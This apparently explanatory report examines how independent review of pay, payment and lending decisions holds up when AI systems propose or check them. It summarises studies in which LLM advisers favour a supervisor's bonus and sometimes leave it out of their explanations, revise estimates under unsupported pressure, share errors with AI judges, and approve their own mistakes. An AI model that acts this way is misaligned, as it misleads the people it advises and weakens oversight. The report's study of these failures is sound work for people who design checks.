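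Some of the increase might be reasonable, since any adviser may want to save money when income falls short. So and Imas therefore treat only the extra increase under the CEO as a sign of "loyalty capture". They use this term for when a reporting relationship biases recommendations towards a supervisor's personal interests without any instruction to do so. The increase was 3.8 points larger under the CEO than under the auditor, with a p-value of 0.065 on a one-sided test, which looks only for an effect in the expected direction. The two-sided p-value is 0.129, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.1 to 8.6 points. Combining the board and auditor results gives a difference of 4.2 points and a one-sided p-value of 0.027, but So and Imas did not correct for multiple comparisons. The main experiment is therefore only weak evidence that the reporting line changes the advice.

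A follow-up test that varied who received the bonus is more persuasive. Four of the models reported to the CEO in every trial, but the bonus went either to the CEO or to another executive of similar rank. Recommended cuts rose by 12.2 points when the CEO received the bonus and by 4.2 points when the other executive did. The 8.0-point difference (one-sided p = 0.008) was in the same direction in all four models.

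In a third version of this test, nobody's bonus was at stake, but the company risked missing the earnings forecast it had given investors. Cuts then rose by 13.6 points, about as much as for the supervisor's bonus. Because this version changes the goal as well as the beneficiary, So and Imas consider it less comparable. The result still suggests that the models tended to pursue whatever short-term target the documents presented. That tendency could account for part of their response to the CEO's bonus, but it does not explain why they responded so much less to the other executive's bonus.

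Some recommendations seemed chosen to meet the bonus target. Funding the research at exactly $45,000 would save the $30,000 needed to reach it. Models reporting to the CEO recommended this amount in 30 of 320 trials when the bonus was at risk and in none when it was safe. Models reporting to the auditor recommended it in 13 of 320 trials when the bonus was at risk and in none of 318 when it was safe.

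A reviewer would not always find the bonus in the written advice. In one trial, the model reasoned that ending the research would secure the bonus, but that the bonus should not be the main driver of the decision. Its explanation to the CEO recommended ending the programme and cited the lead chemist's departure and pressure on margins, but did not mention the bonus. So and Imas caution that a short explanation may omit things for innocent reasons, so the omission does not prove concealment. In other trials, the model openly gave the bonus as a reason but did not call it a conflict of interest.

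Five of the eight models (Grok 3 Mini, ERNIE 4.5, DeepSeek R1, Seed 2.0 Mini and Qwen 3 80B) recommended significantly larger cuts when the CEO's bonus was at risk, by 9.5 to 18.8 points. The other three, OpenAI's o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, showed no significant increase. After pilot tests, So and Imas chose the eight to include some models they expected to respond strongly and others weakly, so the proportion affected is not an estimate of how common the problem is. Most of the models date from 2024 or 2025, several are small, and the leading models of late 2026 are far more capable.

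In another follow-up, the difference remained even when the documents gave an authoritative figure, between $70,000 and $400,000, for the value the company would lose by ending the research. The gap between CEO and auditor reporting was 7.8 points across six models, mainly because models reporting to the auditor recommended smaller cuts when the bonus was at risk. This excludes DeepSeek R1, which So and Imas left out after seeing its unusual results. With R1 included, the gap was 4.2 points.

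### Instructions that reduced the bias

So and Imas added one sentence to the instructions of models reporting to the CEO. The table shows how much the recommended cuts still rose across four models when the bonus was at risk.

| Added instruction | Increase in recommended cuts (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 9.7 |
| Imagine that an outside auditor will review the advice | 11.1 |
| Identify any conflicts of interest before recommending | 7.3 |
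| Consider all stakeholders, not only the supervisor | 10.3 |
| Treat the CEO's $250,000 bonus as a conflict that must not influence the advice | 1.9 |

Only the last instruction made a statistically clear difference, reducing the increase by 81%. Changes to the models may have contributed, because So and Imas collected the original results in April and tested this instruction in July. The instruction also requires the company to know about the conflict in advance. A finance department can easily name the CEO's bonus, but it may not know that a manager's brother-in-law owns the supplier.

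The imagined auditor made no measurable difference, so this result does not support replacing a review with a sentence about one. A real auditor could still be useful, because they can reject the recommendation.

So and Imas tested AI as a proposer, in one kind of business decision and without a human comparison group. An AI reviewer might behave differently. An employer that wants an AI to check managers' bonus proposals could adapt the study's method by sending the AI the same proposal many times and changing only whether the AI's supervisor would gain. If the verdict changes with the supervisor's interest, the employer should not rely on that system as an independent reviewer.

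### Disagreement without evidence

An AI system with no stake in a decision can still fail as a check if it changes its answer whenever somebody disagrees. Wang (2026) tested this with much newer models in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*. Each model played a senior associate at an audit firm, examining a fictional manufacturer's accounts. In one case the company had set aside $850,000 for bills its customers might not pay, while the audit team expected $1.9 million to $2.0 million.

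The model gave its own estimate and then received a message, with no reasons or documents, saying that someone had reviewed the estimate and considered it too high or too low. That person was the partner in charge of the audit, a colleague of equal rank, a reviewer from another audit firm, or the client's chief financial officer (CFO), who has an obvious interest in the company's own figure. Wang ran 9,050 follow-ups, including neutral requests to confirm the estimate, on 12 model settings, some of which were the same model with a different amount of reasoning.

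The partner's unsupported opinion significantly shifted the average estimate from that under the neutral request in nine of the 12 settings. The colleague's and the outside reviewer's opinions each did so in seven. After a correction for testing 12 settings, these counts fall to eight for the partner, three for the colleague and six for the outside reviewer. The CFO was much less successful at pulling estimates towards the company's figure.

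| Model | How often the outside reviewer changed the estimate, in either direction | How often the CFO lowered it towards the company's figure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | Never |
| GPT-6 Sol (three settings) | 12–22% | Never |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15% | Never |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | Never |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 11% | Never |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 72% | About a third of trials |
| Gemma 4 31B (two settings) | 97% | Almost never |
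| Qwen3.8 27B (two settings) | 87–99% | About a quarter of trials |

The Qwen figures should be treated with caution because those models also changed many estimates after the neutral request. Rank had a large effect on some models and almost none on others. Claude Sonnet 5.5 moved its estimates further for the partner than for the colleague, on average by 25% of the gap between the company's figure and the audit team's, which would be about $275,000 in the case above.

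The GPT-6 models and Claude Opus 5.5 revised only towards the more conservative estimate and almost never towards the company's figure, whoever asked. Most of the other models moved in whichever direction the critic wanted. A reviewer who asks only whether an estimate is too low could therefore push even the steadier models towards needless caution. It is unclear which direction these models would treat as conservative for a raise, since overpaying and underpaying both do harm.

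Some messages from the partner hinted at a promotion, and some from the CFO hinted at a job with the client. Neither hint made the models more compliant. The hints raised the share of cases that the models referred to a manager or partner by 41 percentage points, compared with a message of similar length about routine matters. Revisions also became smaller, but Wang notes that both hints contained praise, which may explain part of that effect. The models called the job offer a threat to their independence far more often than they did the promotion, and Claude Opus 5.5 never described the promotion that way.

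So and Imas found recommendations that favoured a CEO, while Wang found models that resisted a CFO. These findings can be reconciled because Wang's CFO works for the company under audit, and the person in the supervisor's position is the partner, whose opinion did influence the models. Both sets of results suggest that an AI system may handle an obvious outside interest well and still be too ready to accommodate the person it works for. Human auditors showed a similar weakness in earlier experiments cited by Wang, where they were more willing to sign off on a materially misstated balance if a superior told them to, though nobody has yet given people the same test as the models.

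### When a judgement should change

If the partner tells an AI agent that its proposal of $1.95 million is too high and the agent returns with $1.6 million, the company seems to have two judgements in agreement but has only the partner's. Wang found that models which revised an estimate usually worked out the new figure again from the case materials and mentioned the critic in only a minority of explanations. A later reader could not tell where the change came from unless the company had recorded the whole exchange. Two AI systems that review each other could reach agreement in the same way, and they may also share errors if they run on the same model.

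To prevent this, Wang proposes that a challenge without evidence, whoever makes it, should lead to a request for evidence and leave the estimate unchanged. Auditing standards already treat a client's unsupported disagreement this way, and Wang would extend the rule to colleagues and superiors. Nobody has tested whether adding it to a model's instructions works. The models can respond to evidence, however. When Wang supplied three documents supporting the company's explanation, the estimates moved significantly towards the company's figure in 11 of the 12 settings, closing about 10 to 70% of the gap.

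The rule needs a definition of evidence broad enough to include new reasons based on information already in the file. If an analyst points out that a performance rating covers only six months, that should count, because it is a new reason to reconsider the raise. An unsupported opinion that 3% is too high should not count, even if it comes from the head of the department.

Stopping a decision also requires less evidence than changing it. A clerk who finds a supplier's new bank details odd should be able to hold the payment before she can prove anything, since the purpose of the hold is to find out whether they are genuine. If she had to wait for proof, a fraudulent payment would usually go through first. The rule also protects her if she is told that the CFO wants the payment made today, because that is not evidence of whose account it is.

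The head of department may still choose a different raise for reasons unrelated to the employee, such as a smaller budget. She can approve 2.5% in her own name while the recommendation stays at 3%. If the analyst or the software changes the recommendation to match, the employer no longer has a record that its process supported a higher figure.

A rule like this could make an AI system reject valid objections. Wang cites research in which training a model to resist social pressure also made it worse at updating its answer when given real evidence. A company that adopts the rule should test its system with valid objections as well as baseless ones.

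### Four doubtful reviewers

The manager's superior is the most common reviewer of a pay proposal and often a poor one. He has the authority to stop the proposal and may know the employee's work. But suppose he told the manager in February to keep raises to 3%. If the manager then proposes 3%, perhaps after asking a chatbot that adjusts its answer to the superior's view, the superior is reviewing a figure that he largely chose himself. He is an independent reviewer only if he had no part in the proposal and gains nothing from it. Otherwise, the employer needs someone else to challenge the figure, though the superior's approval may still be necessary because he is the decision-maker.

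A reviewer who shares a bonus pool with the people whose bonuses she reviews has a direct stake in the outcome. Suppose ten managers share $100,000 and the software proposes $15,000 for one of them. If a colleague from the same pool persuades the company to cut this to $10,000, and the other nine divide the savings equally, she gains about $556. Her objection may be sound, but nobody can rely on it without checking it. A credit officer whose bonus grows with the amount the bank lends has the opposite bias, toward approval, because each refusal costs him money.

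Almost every employee has some stake in the employer's results, so the definition cannot require a reviewer to have none. If 5,000 employees share 10% of profits equally, a wrongly paid $20,000 invoice costs each of them 40 cents, which is too little to distort a review. The test should be whether this decision could noticeably change the reviewer's pay, prospects or workload. Workload belongs in the test because a clerk who must spend an hour on the phone for every payment she stops has a reason to approve payments.

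The software vendor knows more about its system than any customer does, but it would be reviewing proposals made by a product it sells. It could lose contracts if it found that its pay tool underpays women. The vendor's test results are useful evidence for a reviewer, especially if they include the data and methods, but they cannot replace the review. In its guidance, the Federal Reserve expects banks to have internal or outside experts validate vendors' models, even though a vendor may withhold its code and data. A second vendor would have no stake in the first one's product, but it would have a reason to raise few objections if the manager whose proposals it checks also decides whether to renew its contract.

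Vendors also change their products. According to National Law Review, the OCC suggests asking whether a vendor must warn a bank before making a material change to a model. Without a warning, an independent reviewer may rely on test results for a version of the model that the bank no longer uses.

The fourth doubtful case is an outsider who lacks the facts. A consultant with no connection to the employer sees an 8% raise among dozens of 3% raises and recommends cutting it. He doesn't know that the employee took over a departed colleague's job in January. He is independent and may have the authority to stop the raise, but he lacks the information the OCC's framework expects a reviewer to have. A company that tells its AI system to accept an outside expert's corrections may replace a good figure with a worse one. In most settings, Wang's outside reviewer, who brought no evidence, moved the models'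 estimates at least as much as the colleague did.

### Independence at the expense of knowledge

The people who know most about a proposal are usually close to whoever made it. The manager knows why the employee deserves an 8% raise, the loan officer has visited the borrower's factory, and the buyer knows that the supplier has changed banks. Each has reasons to want the proposal approved. If an organisation excludes them all from reviewing it, the remaining reviewers may be impartial but easily misled.

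To catch an error, a reviewer must both recognise it and report it, so the share of errors caught is the share recognised multiplied by the share of those reported. Suppose a colleague on the same team recognises 80% of errors but reports only half of those, while an outsider recognises 40% and reports 95% of those. They catch nearly the same share of all errors, 40% for the colleague and 38% for the outsider. If reading the original documents and questioning the people involved raises the outsider's recognition rate to 60%, she catches 57%.

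These rates are invented, but they can go into the earlier formula for supplier payments. With the other inputs unchanged, review pays for itself on payments above about $17,000 with the colleague, $17,900 with the uninformed outsider and $11,900 with the informed one. If the extra reading adds $5 to the cost of each review, the last figure rises to about $15,400, still the lowest of the three. The calculation leaves out another disadvantage of using an outsider who doesn't understand the business, who will probably block more good payments.

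Giving an outside reviewer the relevant information is usually easier than making an insider independent. A company can give an analyst access to employment records in a day, but it cannot make a manager indifferent to his own team. However, the reviewer needs some information from sources other than the proposer. An analyst who relies on the manager's summary of an employee's work learns only what the manager chose to include, and an AI agent's summary of an invoice may repeat the error that the clerk is supposed to find.

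A reviewer who works with the same team for years learns which explanations to doubt, but may also form friendships that weaken their independence. US rules require the lead partner on a listed company's audit to step down after five years, which helps preserve independence but loses some knowledge of the client. The standard in SR 26-2 is only "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity", so each bank decides how much familiarity is too much.

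A firm with four employees may have nobody who is both informed and independent. The owner approves the invoices, her husband keeps the books, and the other two report to her. For larger payments, the best available reviewer is probably an outside accountant who can see the original documents and phone the supplier. But the owner pays his fee, so he is better placed to stop a fraudster's invoice than to refuse a payment she badly wants to make.

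## When several reviewers miss the same error

A forged invoice that fools a company's clerk may also fool the outside accountant who checks it next, even though neither gains anything from paying it. Organisations add reviewers hoping that each will catch what the last one missed. This works poorly if the reviewers make similar mistakes, or if each checks less carefully because someone else is checking too.

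### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose two reviewers examine the same proposals and each misses a share *q* of the errors. If their misses are statistically independent, a miss by one doesn't make a miss by the other any more likely, and both miss a share *q*². Correlated errors are errors that the two tend to miss together. The correlation ρ is 0 if their misses are unrelated and 1 if they miss exactly the same errors. The share that gets past both is

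*q*² + ρ*q*(1 − *q*).

Each reviewer either catches or misses an error, so the result has variance *q*(1 − *q*). Multiplying this variance by ρ gives the covariance, which is the extra share of errors that both reviewers miss. For reviewers who each miss 20% of errors, the formula gives the following results.

| Correlation ρ | Errors that both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
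|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 7.2% | 64% |
| 0.4 | 10.4% | 48% |
| 0.6 | 13.6% | 32% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

Two people who have never met can make highly correlated errors. If both catch every typing error but neither can recognise a forged invoice, they miss exactly the same problems.

The correlation also changes which payments are worth a second review. Suppose 0.1% of the payments that a first reviewer has passed still contain an error, and the costs and recovery rate match the earlier supplier example. A second review then pays for itself on payments above about $42,500 if the reviewers' misses are independent, but only above about $106,000 if ρ is 0.6.

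### How alike the mistakes of LLMs are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 LLMs. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another set, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks. These percentages are not values of ρ, because they don't account for how often both models were wrong. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

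The same study had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, which is closer to a pay decision. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the differences between their ratings and human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of that correlation may come from the human ratings, because if a person gave a résumé an oddly low score, every sensible model would appear to overrate it.

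In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found that, across 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes after adjusting for accuracy.

More recent models fit this pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 cases. The models were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.68). With *q* at 8%, the formula implies that two of the models are both wrong in about 4.8% of cases, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent. This is close to the researchers' finding that shared errors were 7.7 times as common as independence would predict.

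Adding more models helps less than one might expect. If *n* reviewers have an average correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent reviewers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven model families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong in about one case in eleven.

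*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found less overlap. It had models check the work of AI agents against a list of requirements. The errors of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro overlapped by 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. For comparison, two reviewers who each err 20% of the time would share 11% of their combined errors if those errors were independent, and 52% if they were correlated at ρ = 0.6. In the coding tasks, GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict and the other two too lenient, so they had less opportunity to make the same mistake.

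### An AI that reviews an AI

A second copy of the model that made the proposal is probably the worst choice of AI reviewer, although it is the cheapest. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small models answer questions about medical images and then judge their own and one another's wrong answers, without being told which model had written them. For all six, the odds of accepting their own errors were 2.3 to 8.5 times the odds of accepting other models' errors, after adjusting for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were. A model that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would therefore accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

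A model will mark a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer. This is enough to explain a model's bias toward its own answers, and it extends that bias to other models that make similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues found that nine AI judges all gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5 72B, rated 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model as correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model had done better on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

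A model from another company can help if it is good enough. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written. Two reviews by the same Claude model, each in a fresh session, found 42.7% of the errors. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%, which still left more than four in ten undetected. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come more from GPT-5.4's skill than from its difference from Claude. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than Claude at reviewing Claude's work.

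In Hossain and colleagues' results, the errors of leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small, openly available models, but these small models were right only about 66% of the time. Under a version of the formula that allows for unequal error rates, a leading model and a small one would both be wrong in roughly 3.6% of cases, compared with 4.8% for two leading models. But the small model would also object to about a third of the leading model's correct answers. A finance department that gave it a veto over payments would spend most of its time on false alarms.

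A company needs to estimate ρ for its own payments rather than adopt a published value, because how often reviewers miss the same errors depends on the task. It can plant 200 errors in copies of old payments and have both AI systems review them. If each system misses 40 errors, and 24 of those are the same, they jointly miss 12%, and ρ is (0.12 − 0.04) / 0.16, or 0.5. Independent systems would have missed about eight of the same errors. The planted errors should resemble the company's costly past mistakes, since two systems that catch every missing zero may still both accept a forged invoice.

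### Relying on the other reviewer

The formula takes each reviewer's miss rate as fixed, but people may check less when they know somebody else is checking. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. The best-known examples are emergencies where each bystander leaves it to the others to call for help.

*Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* describes an experiment in which participants watched an automated system for failures. Those who believed a crewmate was watching the same system cross-checked it significantly less than the others and were more likely to miss unexpected failures. The effect was smaller when participants expected feedback on their individual performance. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) tested the same idea in two experiments.

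A modest loss of effort can cancel the benefit of a second reviewer. If a clerk working alone misses 20% of errors, and two clerks who rely on each other miss 45% each, 20.25% of errors would get past both, even if their misses were statistically independent. The company would then catch slightly fewer errors than with one clerk, while paying for two reviews.

Something similar can happen in teams of AI agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to build software that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. The researchers had made it impossible to do both, so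 the agents had to choose between safety and cost. The researchers ran each setup about 30 times on each of five models.

The teams' software usually caught fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. More capable models did not always have wider gaps. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17.

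To find the cause, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished software, noticed that it would harm patients and tried to fix it. Agents in teams did all three less often. They tended to keep to their own part of the program, even when they saw a problem that an agent working alone would have fixed. Statistically, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task. The evidence from the news task was weaker, since the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

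The researchers then tried several changes to the teams. The table shows how much each change increased the share of sepsis cases the software caught, in percentage points, compared with the unchanged team. The figures are averages across models, estimated by regression.

| Setup | Gain in cases caught | Share of the gain explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 84% |
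| Group chat | 12.5 (not significant) | 74% |
| Written safety specification | 15.2 | 6% |
| One agent named as safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Safety lead and written specification | 31.8 | 62% |

The safety lead was responsible for the finished software and could change any part of it. The written specification seems instead to have made each programmer more cautious, without making anyone more likely to test the software as a whole. In the news task, the combination brought four of the five models to within a few points of the single agent. On consulting proposals, which the study scored for ethics, an independent ethics lead had a similar benefit for Opus 4.1.

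Adding reviewers was much less effective. The researchers tried a dedicated reviewer for each programmer, programmers who reviewed each other's work, and a manager who reviewed everything. The programmers could not finish a task until a reviewer approved it. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system.

All the agents were Claude models and none of them approved payments, so applying the results to finance takes some guesswork. A higher safety score in the sepsis task also meant higher costs, and how far a hospital should go in that direction is debatable. Still, a company could easily divide up the review of the $20,000 supplier payment in the same way. One agent reads the invoice, another matches it to the order and a third looks up the bank account. Each can do its job correctly while none checks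 why the supplier changed banks last week. Naming one reviewer who answers for the whole payment and can stop it would be an easy precaution.

### Two payment errors at Citigroup

On 11 August 2020, Citibank meant to send about $7.8 million in interest to companies that had lent money to the cosmetics maker Revlon. It sent them nearly $900 million instead, enough to repay a loan that was not due for another three years. The federal district court's 2021 judgment describes how this happened. To make the interest payment, staff had to enter it in the bank's loan software as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, and then direct the principal to an internal Citibank account. This required filling in three fields, but the contractor who prepared the payment filled in only one. A second contractor checked the payment, and a Citibank manager gave final approval. All three people wrongly believed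 that one field was enough.

None of the three reviewers had anything to gain from the error, and they worked for two different employers. But they all misunderstood the software in the same way, so the correlation between their errors on this payment was effectively 1. A fourth reviewer with the same training would probably have approved the payment too.

Some lenders returned the money, but ten held on to about $500 million, and the district court ruled that they could keep it. The Second Circuit's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* overturned that ruling on 8 September 2022, partly because such an unusual payment should have alerted the lenders to a mistake. According to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*, Citibank settled with all ten that December, more than two years after the payment.

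The second error was far larger but did much less damage. In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. *Citi's $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes* (Estrada, 2025) cites Financial Times reporting that a payments employee and a second official assigned to check the transaction before processing both missed the error. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the credit was posted, and the bank reversed the credit several hours later. CNBC's *Another 'near miss'* adds that Citigroup reported the error to the Federal Reserve and the OCC.

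The third employee had different evidence from the first two, who were examining the transaction. The third saw its effect on the balances, where $81 trillion is hard to overlook. This check came after the entry had posted, so it was not a challenge before commitment, although Citigroup said other controls would have stopped any money from leaving the bank.

These cases don't show how often a second check fails, because payments that a checker stops in time rarely make the news. The Financial Times did report, however, that Citigroup had ten near misses of $1 billion or more that year.

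### Four eyes and bribery

Organisations also use the four-eyes principle to prevent dishonesty, assuming that two people are harder to bribe than one. The evidence from laboratory experiments is mixed. In a typical game, one player can offer a bribe to another, who plays an official and decides whether to return the favour. Schickora, in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, found that requiring two officials to decide increased corrupt behaviour. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, added a second person to the briber's side instead. This made no difference when people played once, but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly.

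Schickora's officials made decisions as a team and could exchange messages, so they could talk each other into taking the money. A checker who works separately from the maker, and doesn't know in advance which payments she will review, is harder to recruit. The experiment is therefore evidence against treating a joint decision by two people as a check, but it is weaker evidence about a separate reviewer with a veto. Players in a laboratory also don't risk losing their jobs or going to prison.

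### Making errors less alike

Giving the reviewer different data is probably the most reliable way to reduce overlap in errors. If the pay software and the analyst both rely on the same out-of-date HR database, they will agree on the wrong raise. The analyst needs another source, such as the employee's current contract. Likewise, a phone call to the supplier can expose a forged invoice that would fool any number of people reading it.

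Checking with a different method can also help. For example, ordinary software can look for duplicate invoices that an LLM might miss. But methods that look different may still fail on the same cases. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLMs with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of AI judge, in scoring work against written criteria. The LLMs also made nearly all the errors that one decision model had made with high confidence.

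The reviewer can also answer a different question from the proposer's. At Citibank, all three people considered whether the form was correct. If one of them had asked how much money would leave the bank, the answer would have been about $900 million, not the intended $7.8 million.

The reviewer can also work out an answer before seeing the proposal. This keeps the analyst from anchoring on the software's 3%, but it doesn't help if the analyst lacks the necessary knowledge. When Jin and colleagues' models answered a question again without seeing their earlier wrong answer, they repeated the error or gave an answer compatible with it 79% of the time.

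Jin and colleagues got better results by combining a fresh answer with a narrower question. If the fresh answer disagreed with the original, the model identified a visible detail that would show which was right. A new session then examined the image for that detail without seeing either answer. In an initial test, this caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that the models had previously accepted, but it also overturned 12.1% of the correct ones. An analyst could use the same approach for pay. If he arrives at 5% and the software proposes 3%, he should look for a fact that could explain the difference, such as whether the employee took on a colleague's work in January, and check it. Averaging the two figures would not show which is right.

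The drawback of giving reviewers different questions is that each question may have only one person answering it. If the clerk checks only the bank account and the accountant checks only the amount, nobody catches a wrong account when the clerk misses it, which happens 20% of the time in the earlier example. For the most expensive errors, it is better to have both reviewers check the same fact using different evidence. The clerk can phone the supplier about the new account while the accountant asks the supplier's bank to confirm who owns it.

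## What happens when people review pay and lending decisions

A reviewer with good evidence and nothing to gain may still handle an AI recommendation badly. She may accept it without enough scrutiny (automation bias) or reject it even when following it would give better results (algorithm aversion). Experiments have found both, and a measure that reduces one can make the other worse.

Researchers have mostly tested hiring and lending choices in which one person both reviews the AI's advice and decides. So their results are better evidence of how people treat AI advice than of what a separate reviewer with a veto would add.

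### The European Commission's experiment

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) tested 1,411 people who work in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Most of the researchers work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

The researchers first needed applicants whose performance they could measure, so in February 2023 they had 528 members of the public in the two countries do two tasks. As job applicants, participants added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. As borrowers, they received a loan worth €4.30, which tripled in value, and chose how much to send back, from nothing to the whole sum. An HR professional who later "hired" one of them would earn money for each correct sum, and a banker who "lent" to one would earn whatever that person had returned.

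The researchers then trained two AI systems for each task. The "generic" AI predicted performance from an applicant's age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality. The "fair" AI left out gender and nationality, which lowered measured accuracy from about 91% to 84.5%. All the systems were random forests, which combine many simple decision trees and are much older and simpler than LLMs. Both generic systems strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

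Between June and August 2023, each of the 1,411 professionals chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Of these professionals, 460 worked without AI, 474 saw the fair AI's grades and 477 saw the generic AI's. The screen showed a grade for each characteristic and an overall grade. The researchers told people using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and told people using the fair AI that relying on it would not.

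Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, and they followed neither closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, whichever version they had, but they earned no more than the people without AI. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion.

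The AI's influence was weak, but it was enough to change who benefited. Without AI, participants favoured women over otherwise similar men. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it became a preference for men. The generic AI also biased choices against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

A small amount of compliance with the AI can reverse a small preference. Suppose reviewers working alone choose the woman over the man in 52 of 100 evenly matched pairs. If the AI's grades lead them to switch five of those choices to the man, they choose the woman in only 47 pairs, although the other 95 decisions are unchanged. A company that saw its reviewers disagree with the software nearly half the time could easily conclude, wrongly, that the software's bias did no harm.

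Reviewers also applied their own preferences. Before making any choices, they had said which characteristics mattered to them and which type of applicant they favoured. German and Italian reviewers tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. These preferences affected their choices about as much with the fair AI as with the generic AI or no AI. Reviewers could still see gender and nationality on the screen, so both continued to influence decisions even when they were removed from the AI.

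In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals said they represented their employer's perspective, and they did not express willingness to challenge its guidelines. If their company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. An employer therefore may not be able to rely on its reviewers' sense of fairness to correct a biased policy.

Adding up numbers, the task in the experiment, is a poor substitute for a real job. The AI also showed plus and minus signs instead of the fluent written argument an LLM can give for its recommendation. People may find a written argument harder to dismiss.

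### Participants who followed the bias

A University of Washington study found much stronger compliance. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked people recruited online to choose candidates to interview for 16 occupations, from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. The analysis covered 528 participants and 1,526 decisions.

For each vacancy, participants read five résumés and had four minutes to pick three. Four candidates were qualified. Two of them were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. Their names and membership of student or cultural organisations signalled their race, and all were men. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, so anyone who picked only qualified candidates had to choose more people from one racial group than the other.

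The researchers simulated the AI's advice. In the "moderate" version, it favoured either White candidates or the comparison group, by about the same margin as three real language models had favoured White candidates when the researchers used them to rank résumés. In the "severe" version, it recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The table shows the statistical model's estimates of how often participants picked more White candidates than candidates from the comparison group.

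| AI advice | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| One candidate from each group | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favoured White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderately favoured the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Recommended only White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Recommended only the other group | 9% | 14% |

When the AI was moderately biased, Wilson and colleagues found no significant difference between its choices and the participants'. When the bias was severe, participants resisted it a little but still mostly followed it. They followed the bias whichever direction it ran, so the results can't be explained by the AI merely giving them an excuse to act on their own prejudice.

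A low opinion of the AI gave participants limited protection from its influence. Even among those who rated its advice as poor, severe advice against White candidates for high-status jobs lowered the probability of favouring them by about 45 percentage points. An organisation will therefore learn little about how much the software influences reviewers by asking whether they trust it.

However, the design made it easy to follow the AI. The researchers had matched the four qualified candidates closely, so participants lost nothing obvious by accepting its advice. Participants received a fixed fee and had about a minute for each qualified résumé. Most were not professional recruiters. In 345 of the original 2,300 decisions, participants picked the unqualified candidate, and the researchers excluded those decisions as a sign of inattention.

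### Bankers with the final say

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports a September 2021 test of how staff at a large German savings bank used AI to assess personal loans as investments for customers. The AI, a neural network trained on about 1.06 million past loans, predicted defaults with 73% accuracy from seven facts, including the borrower's income and the loan's interest rate.

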